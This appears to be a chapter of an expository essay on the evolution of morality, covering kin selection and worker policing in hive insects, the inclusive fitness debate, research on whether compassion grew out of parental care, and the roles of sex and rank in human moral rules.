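### Why workers police one another

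Relatives who aren't clones can still disagree about who should breed. Wild and West illustrate this with a queen and one worker. Suppose their relatedness is 1/2, and whichever one breeds has 100 offspring with the other's help. In Hamilton's terms, helping is worth 50 offspring to the worker. If they swapped roles, the worker would gain another 50 and the queen would lose 50. If they were clones, swapping would make no difference to either.

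Mothers and daughters can disagree for a similar reason. *Extraordinary siblings* notes that a mother has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own young but 1/4 to her grandchildren, so she can gain by getting her daughter to raise siblings instead of her own young. Rees-Baylis and colleagues modelled mothers who do this by underfeeding some of their young, and found that helping could then evolve at lower relatedness. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that the situations they modelled have never occurred in nature.

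Unmated workers can produce sons, which creates another source of conflict. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to her brother, the queen's son, so all else being equal, she does better to raise her own sons. How she should treat other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with.

Two workers always share a mother, which contributes 1/4 to their relatedness. If n fathers are equally represented, they have a 1/n chance of also sharing a father, which would contribute another 1/2. Their average relatedness is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2n). A worker passes half of her genes to her son, so another worker's relatedness to him is half of that figure:

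1/8 + 1/(4n)

If all the workers in a colony have the same father, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8, which is more than her 1/4 to her brothers. With two fathers, both are 1/4. With more than two, she is less related to other workers' sons than to her brothers, and with ten, her relatedness to those sons is only 0.15. A worker in such a colony gains by destroying other workers' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead, and honeybee workers do eat one another's eggs. Biologists call this worker policing, and it includes attacks on workers whose ovaries have started to develop.

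Every worker would still gain by laying eggs of her own if she could get away with it. When policing is thorough, few of these eggs survive, so workers gain little by laying them. The interests of thousands of workers who never breed can therefore still conflict, because each has an interest in breaking the rule and in stopping everyone else from doing so. That is closer to human attitudes to tax evasion than to the selfless devotion of Street's social insects.

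The formula only partly predicts what happens in real colonies. Red honey ant queens have an effective average of 2.82 mates, so workers should police each other. Yet *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports that in one colony with about 3.5 effective fathers, workers had produced 12 of the 18 males. Egg-laying workers may escape notice in the nest's many small chambers. Bumblebee queens typically mate once, so relatedness alone gives workers no reason to police. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of the males in that Central American species. In the well-studied *Bombus terrestris*, however, the queen produces most of them.

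Selection can also favor policing because egg-laying workers do less work. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes colony efficiency as a reason for policing, alongside the older explanation based on relatedness. A rough calculation can combine the two. In a colony with one father, a worker is related to a nephew by 3/8 and to a brother by 1/4, so a nephew is worth one and a half brothers to her. She should still destroy the nephew's egg if raising him would deprive the colony of more than one and a half brothers. Where policing evolved for this reason, whether workers refrain from laying eggs would depend on enforcement even among full sisters.

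### Few young or many

Hamilton's rule treats offspring as interchangeable units, but losing two offspring matters little to a cod, while two may be all a human mother ever has. This difference comes from a trade-off between the number of young and parental investment, which is whatever a parent gives one offspring that leaves the parent less able to have others.

A hypothetical parent has 100 units of food and effort to divide among its young. If it produces 100 young with one unit each and 1 percent survive, it leaves one survivor on average. If it produces ten with ten units each and 30 percent survive, it leaves three. If it produces two with 50 units each and 90 percent survive, it leaves 1.8. Selection would favour producing ten. These numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. For example, if predators ate drifting larvae more or less at random, extra care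 would hardly improve survival, and the parent with 100 young would do best.

When young are few and need care to survive, selection is more likely to produce strong motives for protecting each one. Humans fit this pattern, but species with many young can also care for them. Honeybee nurses feed thousands of larvae that couldn't develop without them, yet the colony routinely loses foragers. An intelligent species with that history might be tender towards its young and casual about the deaths of adults.

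The trade-off also causes conflict within families. A parent is equally related to all its young, so it gains by giving food to whichever will benefit most. A young animal in a two-parent species values a full sibling's gain only half as much as its own, so it should try to take food until the sibling loses twice as much as it gains. Young clones would have no such reason to compete. If human ideas of fair shares come partly from squabbles between siblings, a clonal species might have had less need for such ideas.

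### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Wilson and two mathematical biologists, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, attacked inclusive fitness theory in the journal *Nature*. Woodford (2019) writes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the article was especially polarising because Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents. He already had doubts in 2005, when he and the biologist Bert Hölldobler argued that eusocial colonies can begin among animals that are not closely related. Harvard University's *How ant (and human) societies might grow* describes one of their examples, a carpenter bee that lives in pairs of a queen and a worker. The worker usually stays if she is unrelated to the queen and leaves if she is related.

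Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that ordinary models of natural selection could explain eusociality more simply. They said that relatedness results from social life rather than causing it, and described workers as "robots" built by the queen. If they were right, workers would have no separate interests and the policing calculation would be misconceived.

More than 130 biologists signed the best-known reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011). They argued that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection and that its critics had confused the theory with simplified models of particular cases. They also noted that the theory had explained up to 96 percent of the variation between species in how animals divide investment between sons and daughters. Studies in ecology and evolution explain 5.4 percent of variation on average, although comparing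 an average with a best case overstates the theory's advantage.

In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) changed the assumptions of the critics' model. The simpler version of that model had made helpers genetically identical to those they helped, so it could not show whether relatedness mattered. Liao and colleagues let some offspring move between nests before deciding whether to help. When offspring joined nests at random, making relatedness zero, helping failed to evolve even if it raised the queen's birth rate a thousandfold. Except when all were clones, helping evolved under much broader conditions if the queen's genes, rather than the offspring's, controlled whether offspring stayed. Workers in the model therefore have interests of their own, which can conflict with the queen's.

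Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that these changes represented hypothetical phenomena irrelevant to how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that the critics now said only that other factors decide the outcome when relatedness is high and constant. Hamilton's rule already implies this, since changing b or c can reverse the result while r stays the same.

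Much of the remaining argument is about what b and c mean when the effects of helping don't add up. Suppose one guard cannot hold a nest entrance but two can. The benefit of standing guard then depends on what the other animal does, and no single value of b describes it. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives a family of rules with extra terms for such cases. The familiar rule is the version for linear and independent effects. A reviewer thought the paper, by one of the theory's harshest critics, might be "a big step towards reconciliation". Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the framework but points out that, like the usual statistical version of Hamilton's rule, it describes selection that has already happened and does not predict its outcome.

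The wider dispute continues. Fromhage and colleagues recently proposed replacing inclusive fitness with a measure that also counts the offspring an animal has thanks to help from others. Wild and West replied in November 2026 that the proposal rests on a misunderstanding and makes the double-counting error described above, which its proponents must then correct. The disagreement matters less for predicting the values of other species than it might seem, because both sides now accept that relatedness affects whether costly helping evolves. Cases in which many animals' efforts combine, such as nest defence, remain unsettled, and the simple calculations are less reliable for them.

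### Helping and its motives

Biologists often describe these calculations as if organisms made choices. Wild and West write of the value an actor places on others' offspring, and of an animal that leaves home after a "change of heart", but they add that such language is only a device. Motives play no part in Hamilton's rule or in the biological definition of altruism.

A worker who feeds her sisters instead of breeding may love them or think it her duty. She may want to lay eggs but fear attack, or her ovaries may never develop and she may feel nothing about it. If all such workers raise the same number of sisters and give up the same number of offspring, Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for each. A worker doesn't need to know who her relatives are, either. If she helps anyone who smells of her nest, she will mostly help kin, though she would help an unrelated impostor with the same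 smell just as readily. Intelligent descendants of such insects might feel loyal to those they live with and care nothing for genetic relatedness.

Once such workers could argue about how to live, their motive for not breeding would matter a great deal. Those who had abstained out of fear might abolish policing as soon as they could agree to, while those who had abstained out of love for their sisters might see no reason to abolish it.

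## Evidence that human compassion grew out of parental care

Hamilton's rule leaves out what an animal feels when it helps. Mammals are the best animals in which to study such feelings, because researchers can record and even switch off the brain systems that move a mother to protect her young. A long-standing hypothesis holds that human compassion, the distress at another's suffering and the wish to relieve it, grew out of these systems. On this view, they first bound mothers to helpless infants, and later mates, friends and even strangers came to arouse some of the same feelings. If so, a species whose ancestors never cared for helpless young might lack compassion, or feel it only in situations that would puzzle us.

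### From parental love to wider sympathy

Darwin held an early version of this view. He derived conscience from the social instincts, and among these he gave most weight to the "parental and filial affections". Most of the philosophers he read traced moral feeling to reason instead, according to Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (2021). Darwin thought reason could not explain why a man rushes to save a drowning child without stopping to weigh the risks. He told Cobbe that it also could not explain why people sympathise so much more with someone they love than with someone they care little about. Both facts make sense if sympathy began as love within families.

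In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that the brain circuits animals use to look after themselves changed in mammals, so that a mother also responds to her infant's cold or hunger as something to put right. Oxytocin, a hormone that helps trigger birth and milk release and also acts in the brain, is central to her account. Further small changes could have extended the mother's concern to mates, kin and friends. In this account, moral rules came later, as communities worked out how to live together.

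In 2013 the psychologist Stephanie Preston argued that altruism grew out of caring for offspring, starting from the way mother rats fetch pups that have strayed from the nest. On her account, people are most likely to rush to a stranger's aid when the situation resembles that of a stray pup: the victim is helpless and distressed and needs help at once, and the onlooker knows what to do. Darwin's drowning child fits this description well, but a slow famine on another continent doesn't, which may be partly why the famine moves people less.

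The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy gave more weight to carers other than the mother. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she argued that ancestral mothers could not have raised such slow-growing children alone. Babies who were good at engaging fathers, grandmothers and other helpers were more likely to survive, and this favoured an unusual interest in what other people feel and intend. Shared infant care is fairly rare, occurring in about 9 percent of bird species and 3 percent of mammals, according to CARTA's *Cooperative Breeding*. Helpers provide some care and food for infants in around 20 percent of primate species, but humans are the only apes among them.

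Churchland and Preston trace compassion to maternal care, which humans share with all other mammals, including mice and whales. Hrdy traces it to care from individuals other than the parents, which most mammals lack but hive insects have, since worker bees spend much of their lives feeding larvae that are not their own. The two accounts therefore lead to quite different guesses about a mind descended from bees.

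### Comforting among voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Both parents tend the pups, and grown offspring may stay to help. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents* (2016), Burkett, Andari and colleagues separated voles that lived together and gave one of each pair five mild foot shocks over 24 minutes, each paired with a tone. Its cagemate saw none of this. When the two met again, the cagemate started grooming the shocked vole sooner, and groomed it for longer, than after a separation without shocks. Shocked voles that spent five minutes alone afterward behaved more anxiously on a raised maze than unshocked ones, but those that spent the five minutes with their cagemate behaved normally.

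The groomers also seemed to catch their partner's distress. When a clear barrier with holes in it separated the two, the onlooker's level of corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose and closely tracked its partner's. It did not rise in onlookers that could touch their partner, so comforting may also relieve the animal that does it. The experiment can't rule out that voles groom their mates only to calm themselves, which would not be psychological altruism. *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, by Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022), describes behavior that is a little harder to explain as a soothing habit, because the voles had to learn it. They learned to open a door to let a soaked vole reach safety and became faster at it over repeated sessions, but they did not speed up when the other vole was dry.

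Burkett and colleagues found that prairie voles comforted mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates but not strangers. Meadow voles, a closely related species in which males and females mate with many partners and mothers raise pups alone, did not groom a shocked companion any more than usual. Because meadow vole mothers nurse their pups too, this result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that maternal care alone produces comforting between adults. Burkett and colleagues note that most macaques don't console one another either, and conclude that comforting emerges only under particular social conditions.

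Caring for a companion in pain does not seem to require pair bonds. House mice form no lasting attachments as adults, yet *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries. Prairie and meadow voles differ in many ways besides pairing, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

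Burkett and colleagues think that the brain mechanisms of maternal care probably served as the basis for empathy. Their experiments are compatible with this idea but did not test it. To establish that parental care came first, researchers would have to compare many species and show that comforting arose in lineages that already had parental care, and that it used the same brain mechanisms.

### How much depends on oxytocin

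The strongest link between comforting and motherhood in the vole experiments was the hormone oxytocin. When Burkett and colleagues injected voles' brains with a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor, the voles groomed their cagemates as much as usual but no longer gave extra grooming to one that had been shocked. The drug had the same effect when injected only into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region also linked to empathy in humans, but had no effect in a neighbouring region. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, giving female voles extra oxytocin receptors in one reward area of the brain made them friendlier to their partners and more caring towards unfamiliar pups.

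Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Contrary to most expectations, after a week of living with a mate, males and females from all three lines preferred to huddle with that mate rather than with a stranger. The two lines tested as parents spent as much time with their pups as ordinary voles did. The mothers could even nurse, which mice without the receptor cannot do, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning and those that did weighed less.

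In earlier studies, drugs that blocked the receptor stopped prairie voles from forming pair bonds, so the two methods gave conflicting results. Voles that never had the receptor may have developed some other way of bonding, whereas a drug suddenly removes oxytocin's effect in an adult brain that relies on it. The drugs may also have blocked something besides the oxytocin receptor. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs that related hormones had taken over and found none, but could not exclude subtler changes. They tested bonding and parenting but not comforting, so Burkett's result still stands, though we have to interpret the drug's effect more carefully.

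Chemicals other than oxytocin are also involved in comforting. In the mice studied by Geng and colleagues, vasopressin, a close relative of oxytocin, drove grooming and licking. *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that silencing cells that release serotonin reduced comforting in mandarin voles, another species that forms pairs. If several chemicals can support the same behaviour, the absence of oxytocin in an unfamiliar species would be weak evidence that it could not care for others. Fish and birds, in any case, have hormones much like oxytocin.

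The human evidence is weaker. In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people given oxytocin in a nasal spray entrusted more money to a stranger, who could return some of it or keep it all. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. *Oxytocin and Trust*, the team's account, describes 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, half of whom received oxytocin and half a salt solution. The team expected oxytocin to work best on men who had first sat at a table with the other players, but found no effect in that group. Among men who had no such contact, oxytocin may have increased trust in those who were least trusting to begin with, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

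Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, including Declerck, then announced a hypothesis in advance and tested it on 359 low-trusting men. Oxytocin raised the men's trust by roughly 15 percent. When the team added 219 low-trusting people from earlier work, the increase was 16.9 percent, according to *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. Kroll and colleagues had run a replication with 211 people, which Espinosa recommended for Peer Community In, a scientific review service. They found no meaningful effect, even when they pooled their data with Declerck's.

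Oxytocin may therefore make wary men somewhat more trusting, a much smaller effect than its reputation as a general source of human kindness suggests. But giving money to a stranger in the hope of getting more back is a gamble that has little to do with compassion, so the failed replications are better evidence about oxytocin's reputation than about whether compassion began with parental care.

### Helping in 15 primate species

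Hrdy's version, which predicts that the species that share infant care should be the most helpful, has been tested more directly. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species. They placed food in a bowl on a sloping board outside the cage. An animal could bring the food within reach of its companions by pulling a handle and holding on, but it was then too far away to take any itself, and the board slid back when it let go. The animals had already learned to use the handle to feed themselves. Each group had five sessions of 70 trials, alternating with sessions in which the bowl was empty. Burkart and colleagues scored each group by how often its members delivered food in the last two sessions, by which time they had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling brought them nothing.

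The species differed widely. In their last regular session, the lion tamarins, small South American monkeys that share infant care, delivered food in 98.6 percent of trials. The lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in the scored sessions. Burkart and colleagues then tested how well brain size, tolerance at feeding sites, group hunting, several kinds of social bond, and the amount of infant care by animals other than the mother predicted each species' score. Shared infant care was the best predictor. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model fits, it was 16 points better than the next-best predictor, pair bonding, and a gap of ten usually counts as decisive. Species with larger brains were, if anything, slightly less helpful, which is another reason to doubt that intelligence alone produces kindness.

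Humans fitted the pattern. Three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven, delivered about as much food as one would predict from the results for other primates and the amount of shared care in human families. But adults had been telling these children to share for most of their lives, which presumably influenced them even though their teachers left the room during the test. A later study, *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, is also consistent with Hrdy's account. Bonobo mothers raise their infants without the kind of help that human mothers get, and the study found that adult bonobos did not help in the same group test, despite the species' reputation for gentleness.

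The primate result is less secure than a sample of 15 species might suggest. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that, apart from humans, all the species with extensive shared care belonged to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. They probably inherited both their shared care and their helpfulness from a common ancestor. Burkart and colleagues used statistics that allow for relatedness between species, but they still had only about two independent cases of extensive shared care, and anything else that sets marmosets and tamarins apart from other monkeys could explain one of them. Similar tests on more distant lineages, such as birds, are the obvious way to answer this criticism.

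Shared care does not guarantee helping either. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, both of which share infant care, among the animals that showed no helpful tendencies in other experiments. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found that marmoset groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant. Female marmosets have a more ambivalent role than males in raising other females' infants, perhaps because they could be breeding themselves. Insect workers that can lay eggs face the same conflict between helping and breeding.

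Unlike the vole experiments, the board and handle measured unprompted giving, where nobody asks for help or shows distress. Burkart and colleagues note that chimpanzees and other great apes respond to a companion's signs of need. In human children, comforting and sharing develop at different ages and depend on different brain mechanisms, so they may have separate evolutionary histories. Shared infant care might therefore explain unprompted giving without explaining compassion for those who suffer.

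Shared care of the young could explain why humans help people who aren't relatives. In species with shared care, unrelated animals that join a group often behave just like the related helpers. Human foraging bands also contain several couples, each with obligations to in-laws. Burkart and colleagues suggest that a habit of helping could have spread from there to everyone in the group. It would still have been limited to group members, as it was among the voles.

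### Parenting circuits and helpless young

Another approach is to look for parts of the brain that serve both parenting and wider helping. The medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the forebrain, is the centre of parental behaviour in mammals. Damage to it stops female rats from retrieving and grooming pups without otherwise disabling them, and *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that researchers have confirmed the region's importance in mice, marmosets and sheep. Virgin male mice normally attack and kill pups, but when Catherine Dulac's laboratory switched on one type of cell in this region, the males groomed them instead, according to Scientific American.

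In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) tested how hard mice would work to rescue pups that were not their own. They put pups on the far side of a shallow pool, which mice dislike entering, and tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that had lived with them. To the researchers' surprise, the virgins did better than the mothers when the water was 20 millimetres deep, though they were clumsier and often dropped the pups. In a second experiment, some virgins crossed the water and bit through paper lids to free unrelated pups from plastic tubes.

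The brains of the virgins that freed pups showed more activity in a part of the preoptic area involved in parenting, and in the anterior cingulate cortex and other regions linked to empathy, as one would expect if helping relied on the brain systems used for parenting. However, the comparison included only seven animals, and under a stricter analysis only two areas, both in the brainstem, still differed clearly. The animals in need were also pups, so an overlap with parenting is not surprising. The hypothesis needs an overlap between parenting and helping adults. Prokofeva and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot reconstruct the order in which these behaviours evolved.

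Brain scans offer some evidence that parental care and compassion overlap in the human brain. When parents look at their own infant, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula becomes more closely linked, and both regions respond when people see someone in pain, according to *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis*. But both regions are also active in many tasks unrelated to care, so the overlap might only mean that babies and pain both draw attention.

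Parenting circuits can also lead an animal to harm infants. Male African striped mice care for pups in some conditions and kill them in others. *agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* reports that males kept alone after weaning became more caring, while those kept in crowded groups killed more pups. Crowding raised the activity of the gene *Agouti* in the preoptic area, and when researchers raised that activity artificially, males gave less care. So mammalian ancestry can give an animal the capacity both to cherish infants and to kill them, and social conditions affect which it does.

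### Values that might depend on parental care

If compassion grew out of parental care, at least four human values might differ in a species with another evolutionary history. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Value | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Special duties to one's children | Damage to a single brain region stops several kinds of mammal from caring for young | That an inherited pull to care for children is why people regard it as a duty |
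| Tenderness towards the helpless | Virgin mice cross water for unrelated pups; prairie voles comfort distressed companions | That people's tenderness towards sick or frail adults has the same source |
| Horror at the death of infants | Bereaved parents suffer lasting grief and worse health | That horror at the death of other people's infants comes from parental care |
| The sense that each person is irreplaceable | Prairie voles prefer their own mate to a stranger | That attachment to a few individuals led people to regard everyone as irreplaceable |

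The claim that tenderness grew out of parental care has the best support, because experiments have tested the motive directly, at least in rodents. The evidence for special duties is mixed, because feeling drawn to one's children is not the same as having a duty to them, and parental feeling also has effects that few people would call moral. Schaller (2018) connects the human motive for parental care with prejudice and risk aversion as well as with moral judgement. A parent anxious about a child's safety may be less kind to strangers.

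Horror at infant death is hard to trace to parental care because the human evidence, such as the grief of the Malawian mothers, comes from parents who lost their own children. It doesn't show why a person is upset to read about a dead infant in another country. Loving one's own children may not be enough to cause that reaction, since parents in societies that practised infanticide presumably loved the children they kept.

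The sense that each person is irreplaceable has the weakest connection to mammalian motherhood. A mother can be devoted to her young without caring which young they are. Mice keep their pups in a nest and will usually look after any pup they find there. Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix with others in the flock. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours and butts strange lambs away. Both species give milk, but only the ewe treats her own offspring as irreplaceable. Her selectiveness probably comes from the risk of feeding another mother's young, which animals without milk can face too.

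An intelligent species descended from nurse bees might therefore have human-like compassion without the attachment to particular individuals. Hrdy's argument gives some reason to expect such a species to be generous with food and attentive to the needy. But a nurse bee has no larva of her own to pick out from the rest, so her descendants might be distressed by a hungry infant and satisfied once an infant had eaten, without minding much whether it was the same infant.

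## Evidence on what sex and rank contributed to human morality

Honeybee workers cannot mate, so their intelligent descendants might find human rules about adultery, modesty and marriage baffling. Humans also have many rules about whom to obey and what powerful people may do. Both sets of rules may have grown out of the contests over mates and rank that occur in many animals.

### Parental investment and its possible products

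In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers traced rivalry over mates to a difference in parental investment. A man can father a child in minutes, while a woman must carry it for nine months and, for most of human history, also had to nurse it for years. Pregnant and nursing women mostly cannot conceive, so at any moment fewer women than men can start a pregnancy. Men therefore have more reason to compete for partners, and women lose more by choosing badly.

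By the same argument, the roles should reverse where males invest more. In some pipefish, the male carries the eggs and females compete for males. So the argument applies well beyond mammals, although pregnancy and milk make the difference in investment between the sexes especially large in most of them.

Later biologists corrected parts of Trivers's reasoning. Every child has one mother and one father, so if there are as many men as women, both sexes must average the same number of children. A man who deserts one family gains only if he can find another partner, which depends on how many rivals he has. Human fathers often stay and help, so both sexes have reason to be choosy about partners. But a father cannot be as sure as the mother that a child is his, so he risks spending years raising another man's child.

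Evolutionary psychologists have traced several parts of human life to these pressures. Romantic love might keep parents together while their child is helpless. Jealousy might protect against desertion and mistaken paternity, and sexual modesty might reassure a partner. Concern with paternity could explain why so many societies have guarded wives and disinherited illegitimate children. Generosity and art might attract partners.

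The evidence on love and modesty is mainly that they are common. The anthropologists William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer reported in 1992 finding signs of romantic love in 147 of 166 societies. This shows that romantic love is not a European invention, but it doesn't show that it evolved through mate choice, because it could be an extension of the attachment between parents and infants. Donald Brown included sexual modesty in his 1991 list of human universals. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that Brown's list came without data, and they treat its entries as hypotheses.

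### Jealousy

David Buss and colleagues tested a more specific prediction in 1992. If jealousy evolved to protect a man's paternity and a woman's access to a partner's help, sexual infidelity should upset men more and emotional infidelity should upset women more. The researchers asked 202 American students which would upset them more, a partner having passionate sex or falling deeply in love with someone else. Sixty percent of the men chose the sex, but only 17 percent of the women did. In a smaller experiment, men's pulse and sweating also rose more when they imagined the sexual betrayal than the emotional one.

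Critics proposed that the students' answers might reflect beliefs about the opposite sex rather than two inherited kinds of jealousy. Someone who thinks that men often have sex without love, but rarely love without sex, will see a man's falling in love as a double betrayal. Someone who believes the reverse about women will see a woman's sexual infidelity that way. David DeSteno and colleagues reported in 2002 that the difference between men and women disappeared when people rated each betrayal separately. When women had to remember a string of digits while choosing, more of them picked sexual infidelity, which suggests that their usual answer took some thought. Christine Harris found that men's hearts also sped up when they imagined sex that involved no betrayal, so the physical measurements may not have captured jealousy.

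The difference between the sexes has survived these criticisms in a weaker form. A 2012 meta-analysis by Brad Sagarin and colleagues still found a small difference when people used rating scales. In 2020 Brooke Scelza and colleagues published results from 1,048 people in 11 societies, many of them far from any university. Men were again more likely than women to choose sexual infidelity as the worse betrayal, but societies differed a great deal in how much infidelity upset people. Jealousy was more severe where fathers invested more in their children and where affairs were rarer.

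Scelza's team also worked among the Himba, herders in Namibia who openly tolerate lovers outside marriage. Genetic tests showed that other men had fathered 48 percent of the children born to the married couples studied, and the parents could usually tell which ones. So even within one species, concern with paternity varies with how families live.

A clonal species would have no paternity to worry about. A honeybee queen mates during a short period early in life, with males that die in the act, so her descendants would have no lasting partner to guard. But termite kings live with their queens for years, so intelligent termites might have strict rules of fidelity for only the royal couple.

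To show that sex influenced morality, researchers need evidence about what people judge to be wrong, not just about motives such as jealousy, which a person can feel and still think unjustified. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in a comment printed with the survey by Curry and colleagues, cite findings that people committed to one partner are more likely than promiscuous people to oppose recreational drugs. They suggest that this is because drug use is associated with casual sex, which threatens committed couples. But religion could also explain the findings, by making people both more monogamous and more opposed to drugs.

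In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that sexual morality is largely an accident, because disgust evolved for other purposes and people mistake it for moral insight. He remarks that nobody outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig is upset that the man cooperates badly. Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality is about cooperation between partners, parents and rivals. For example, infidelity breaks an agreement, and monogamy reduces fights by sharing out mates. These suggestions are plausible. But Curry and colleagues also argue that people attach shame to masturbation because it is a sign that a man cannot attract a partner, and an account that flexible is hard to test.

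### Virtue as courtship

In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposes that art, language, creativity and morality evolved partly because both sexes preferred partners who displayed them. On morality, he wrote in 2000 that "our ancestors favoured sexual partners who were kind, generous, helpful, and fair" (quoted in Curry, *Morality as Natural History*, 2004). He argued this in detail in *Sexual Selection for Moral Virtues* (2007).

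A peacock's tail indicates health because a sickly bird could not grow one. On Miller's account, generosity and self-control similarly advertise good genes or a good future parent because they demand effort or resources. *Altruism and fairness* (Cela-Conde, Burges and colleagues, 2010) lists 12 features that Miller expected sexually selected virtues to have. For instance, he expected virtues to be heritable and to go with health and intelligence. He also expected that people would show them off during courtship, most of all in young adulthood, and would disparage their rivals' morals.

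Some of this fits everyday experience, and some has support from research. In surveys across many countries, both men and women rate kindness among the most important qualities in a partner. The prediction about age has weaker support, since older adults tend to give more to charity than young ones, though they also have more to give.

People have reason to prefer kind partners whether or not kindness signals good genes, because a kind partner is likely to treat them well and look after the children. Cela-Conde and colleagues note that Miller seems to favour the genetic explanation, while biologists disagree about how much animals gain genetically from being choosy about mates. They also object to his use of agreeableness, a broad personality trait, as evidence. Psychologists define agreeableness partly as altruism, tenderness and trust, so finding that agreeable people are attractive adds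 little to finding that kind people are. In one twin study, agreeableness and conscientiousness were among the personality traits that depended most on environment.

Cela-Conde and colleagues' last objection is that other primates console one another and exchange favours, so human courtship cannot have produced these tendencies from nothing. Miller can accept this, because he claims only that mate choice turned older primate capacities into human virtues. Cela-Conde and colleagues conclude that sexual selection may have played such a role, but that its extent is hard to determine.

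The sterile workers of hive insects show that extensive helping can evolve in animals that never court mates. If Miller is right, intelligent descendants of these insects might still be virtuous but care less about displaying their virtue. They might feed the hungry as readily as humans do but see no point in putting a donor's name on a hospital wing, unless a reputation for generosity won them allies.

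### Rank and the restraint of bullies

Male chimpanzees compete for rank through threats, fights and alliances. Lower-ranking chimpanzees greet higher-ranking ones with submissive grunts, and high-ranking males get a disproportionate share of matings. Gorilla groups usually have one dominant male. Among bonobos, females form alliances that often let them outrank males. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that the common ancestor of these apes and humans probably lived in hierarchies, and that humans inherited that ancestor's tendencies to dominate and to submit.

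Yet many mobile foragers have no chiefs, and no adult man can order another about. Boehm surveyed reports on several dozen small-scale societies in 1993 and developed his findings in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He found that ordinary members of these groups deliberately stopped ambitious individuals from dominating them, usually starting with criticism or ridicule. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, people complain that a successful hunter's kill is hardly worth carrying home, and the hunter is supposed to agree. If a man went on bullying others, the group might ignore his orders, move away from him, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him.

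Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. Weapons may have made this hierarchy possible. Herbert Gintis, an economist who had worked with Boehm, argues in a comment on the survey by Curry and colleagues that once hunters had lethal weapons, any man could kill any other in his sleep. Physical strength, in his view, no longer protected a tyrant, so leaders had to rely on persuasion.

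Boehm argues that people have a drive for dominance but treat one another as equals because they resent that drive in others and combine to restrain it. A species whose members never tried to dominate one another might therefore have no ideal of equality, because it would have no dominance to restrain. Cobbe could have accepted this example, since she thought that nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry in a world without hunger. Such a species might still condemn tyranny, as humans do, once it encountered a tyrant.

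The ethnographic reports are good evidence that foragers punish bullies, but weaker evidence that their equality depends on it. The anthropologist James Woodburn emphasised in 1982 that the most egalitarian foragers move often, store little and can all get food and weapons for themselves. A would-be chief therefore has little to withhold from anyone. Foragers on the northwest coast of North America, who stored large quantities of salmon, had nobles and slaves. Boehm could say that the drive for dominance won there, but the facts also fit the explanation that equality depends mainly on having nothing to hoard. Even among egalitarian foragers, equality was often incomplete, since men had authority over women in some groups.

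People also have reasons to share equally that have nothing to do with bullies. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, explain that when finding food depends mostly on luck, everyone gains by sharing it widely, because today's lucky hunter may come home with nothing tomorrow. When it depends mostly on effort, sharing with everyone loses this advantage. They expect people's sense of fairness to change accordingly. Intelligent hunters with no drive for dominance might therefore insist on equal shares of meat without ever thinking that all persons have equal standing.

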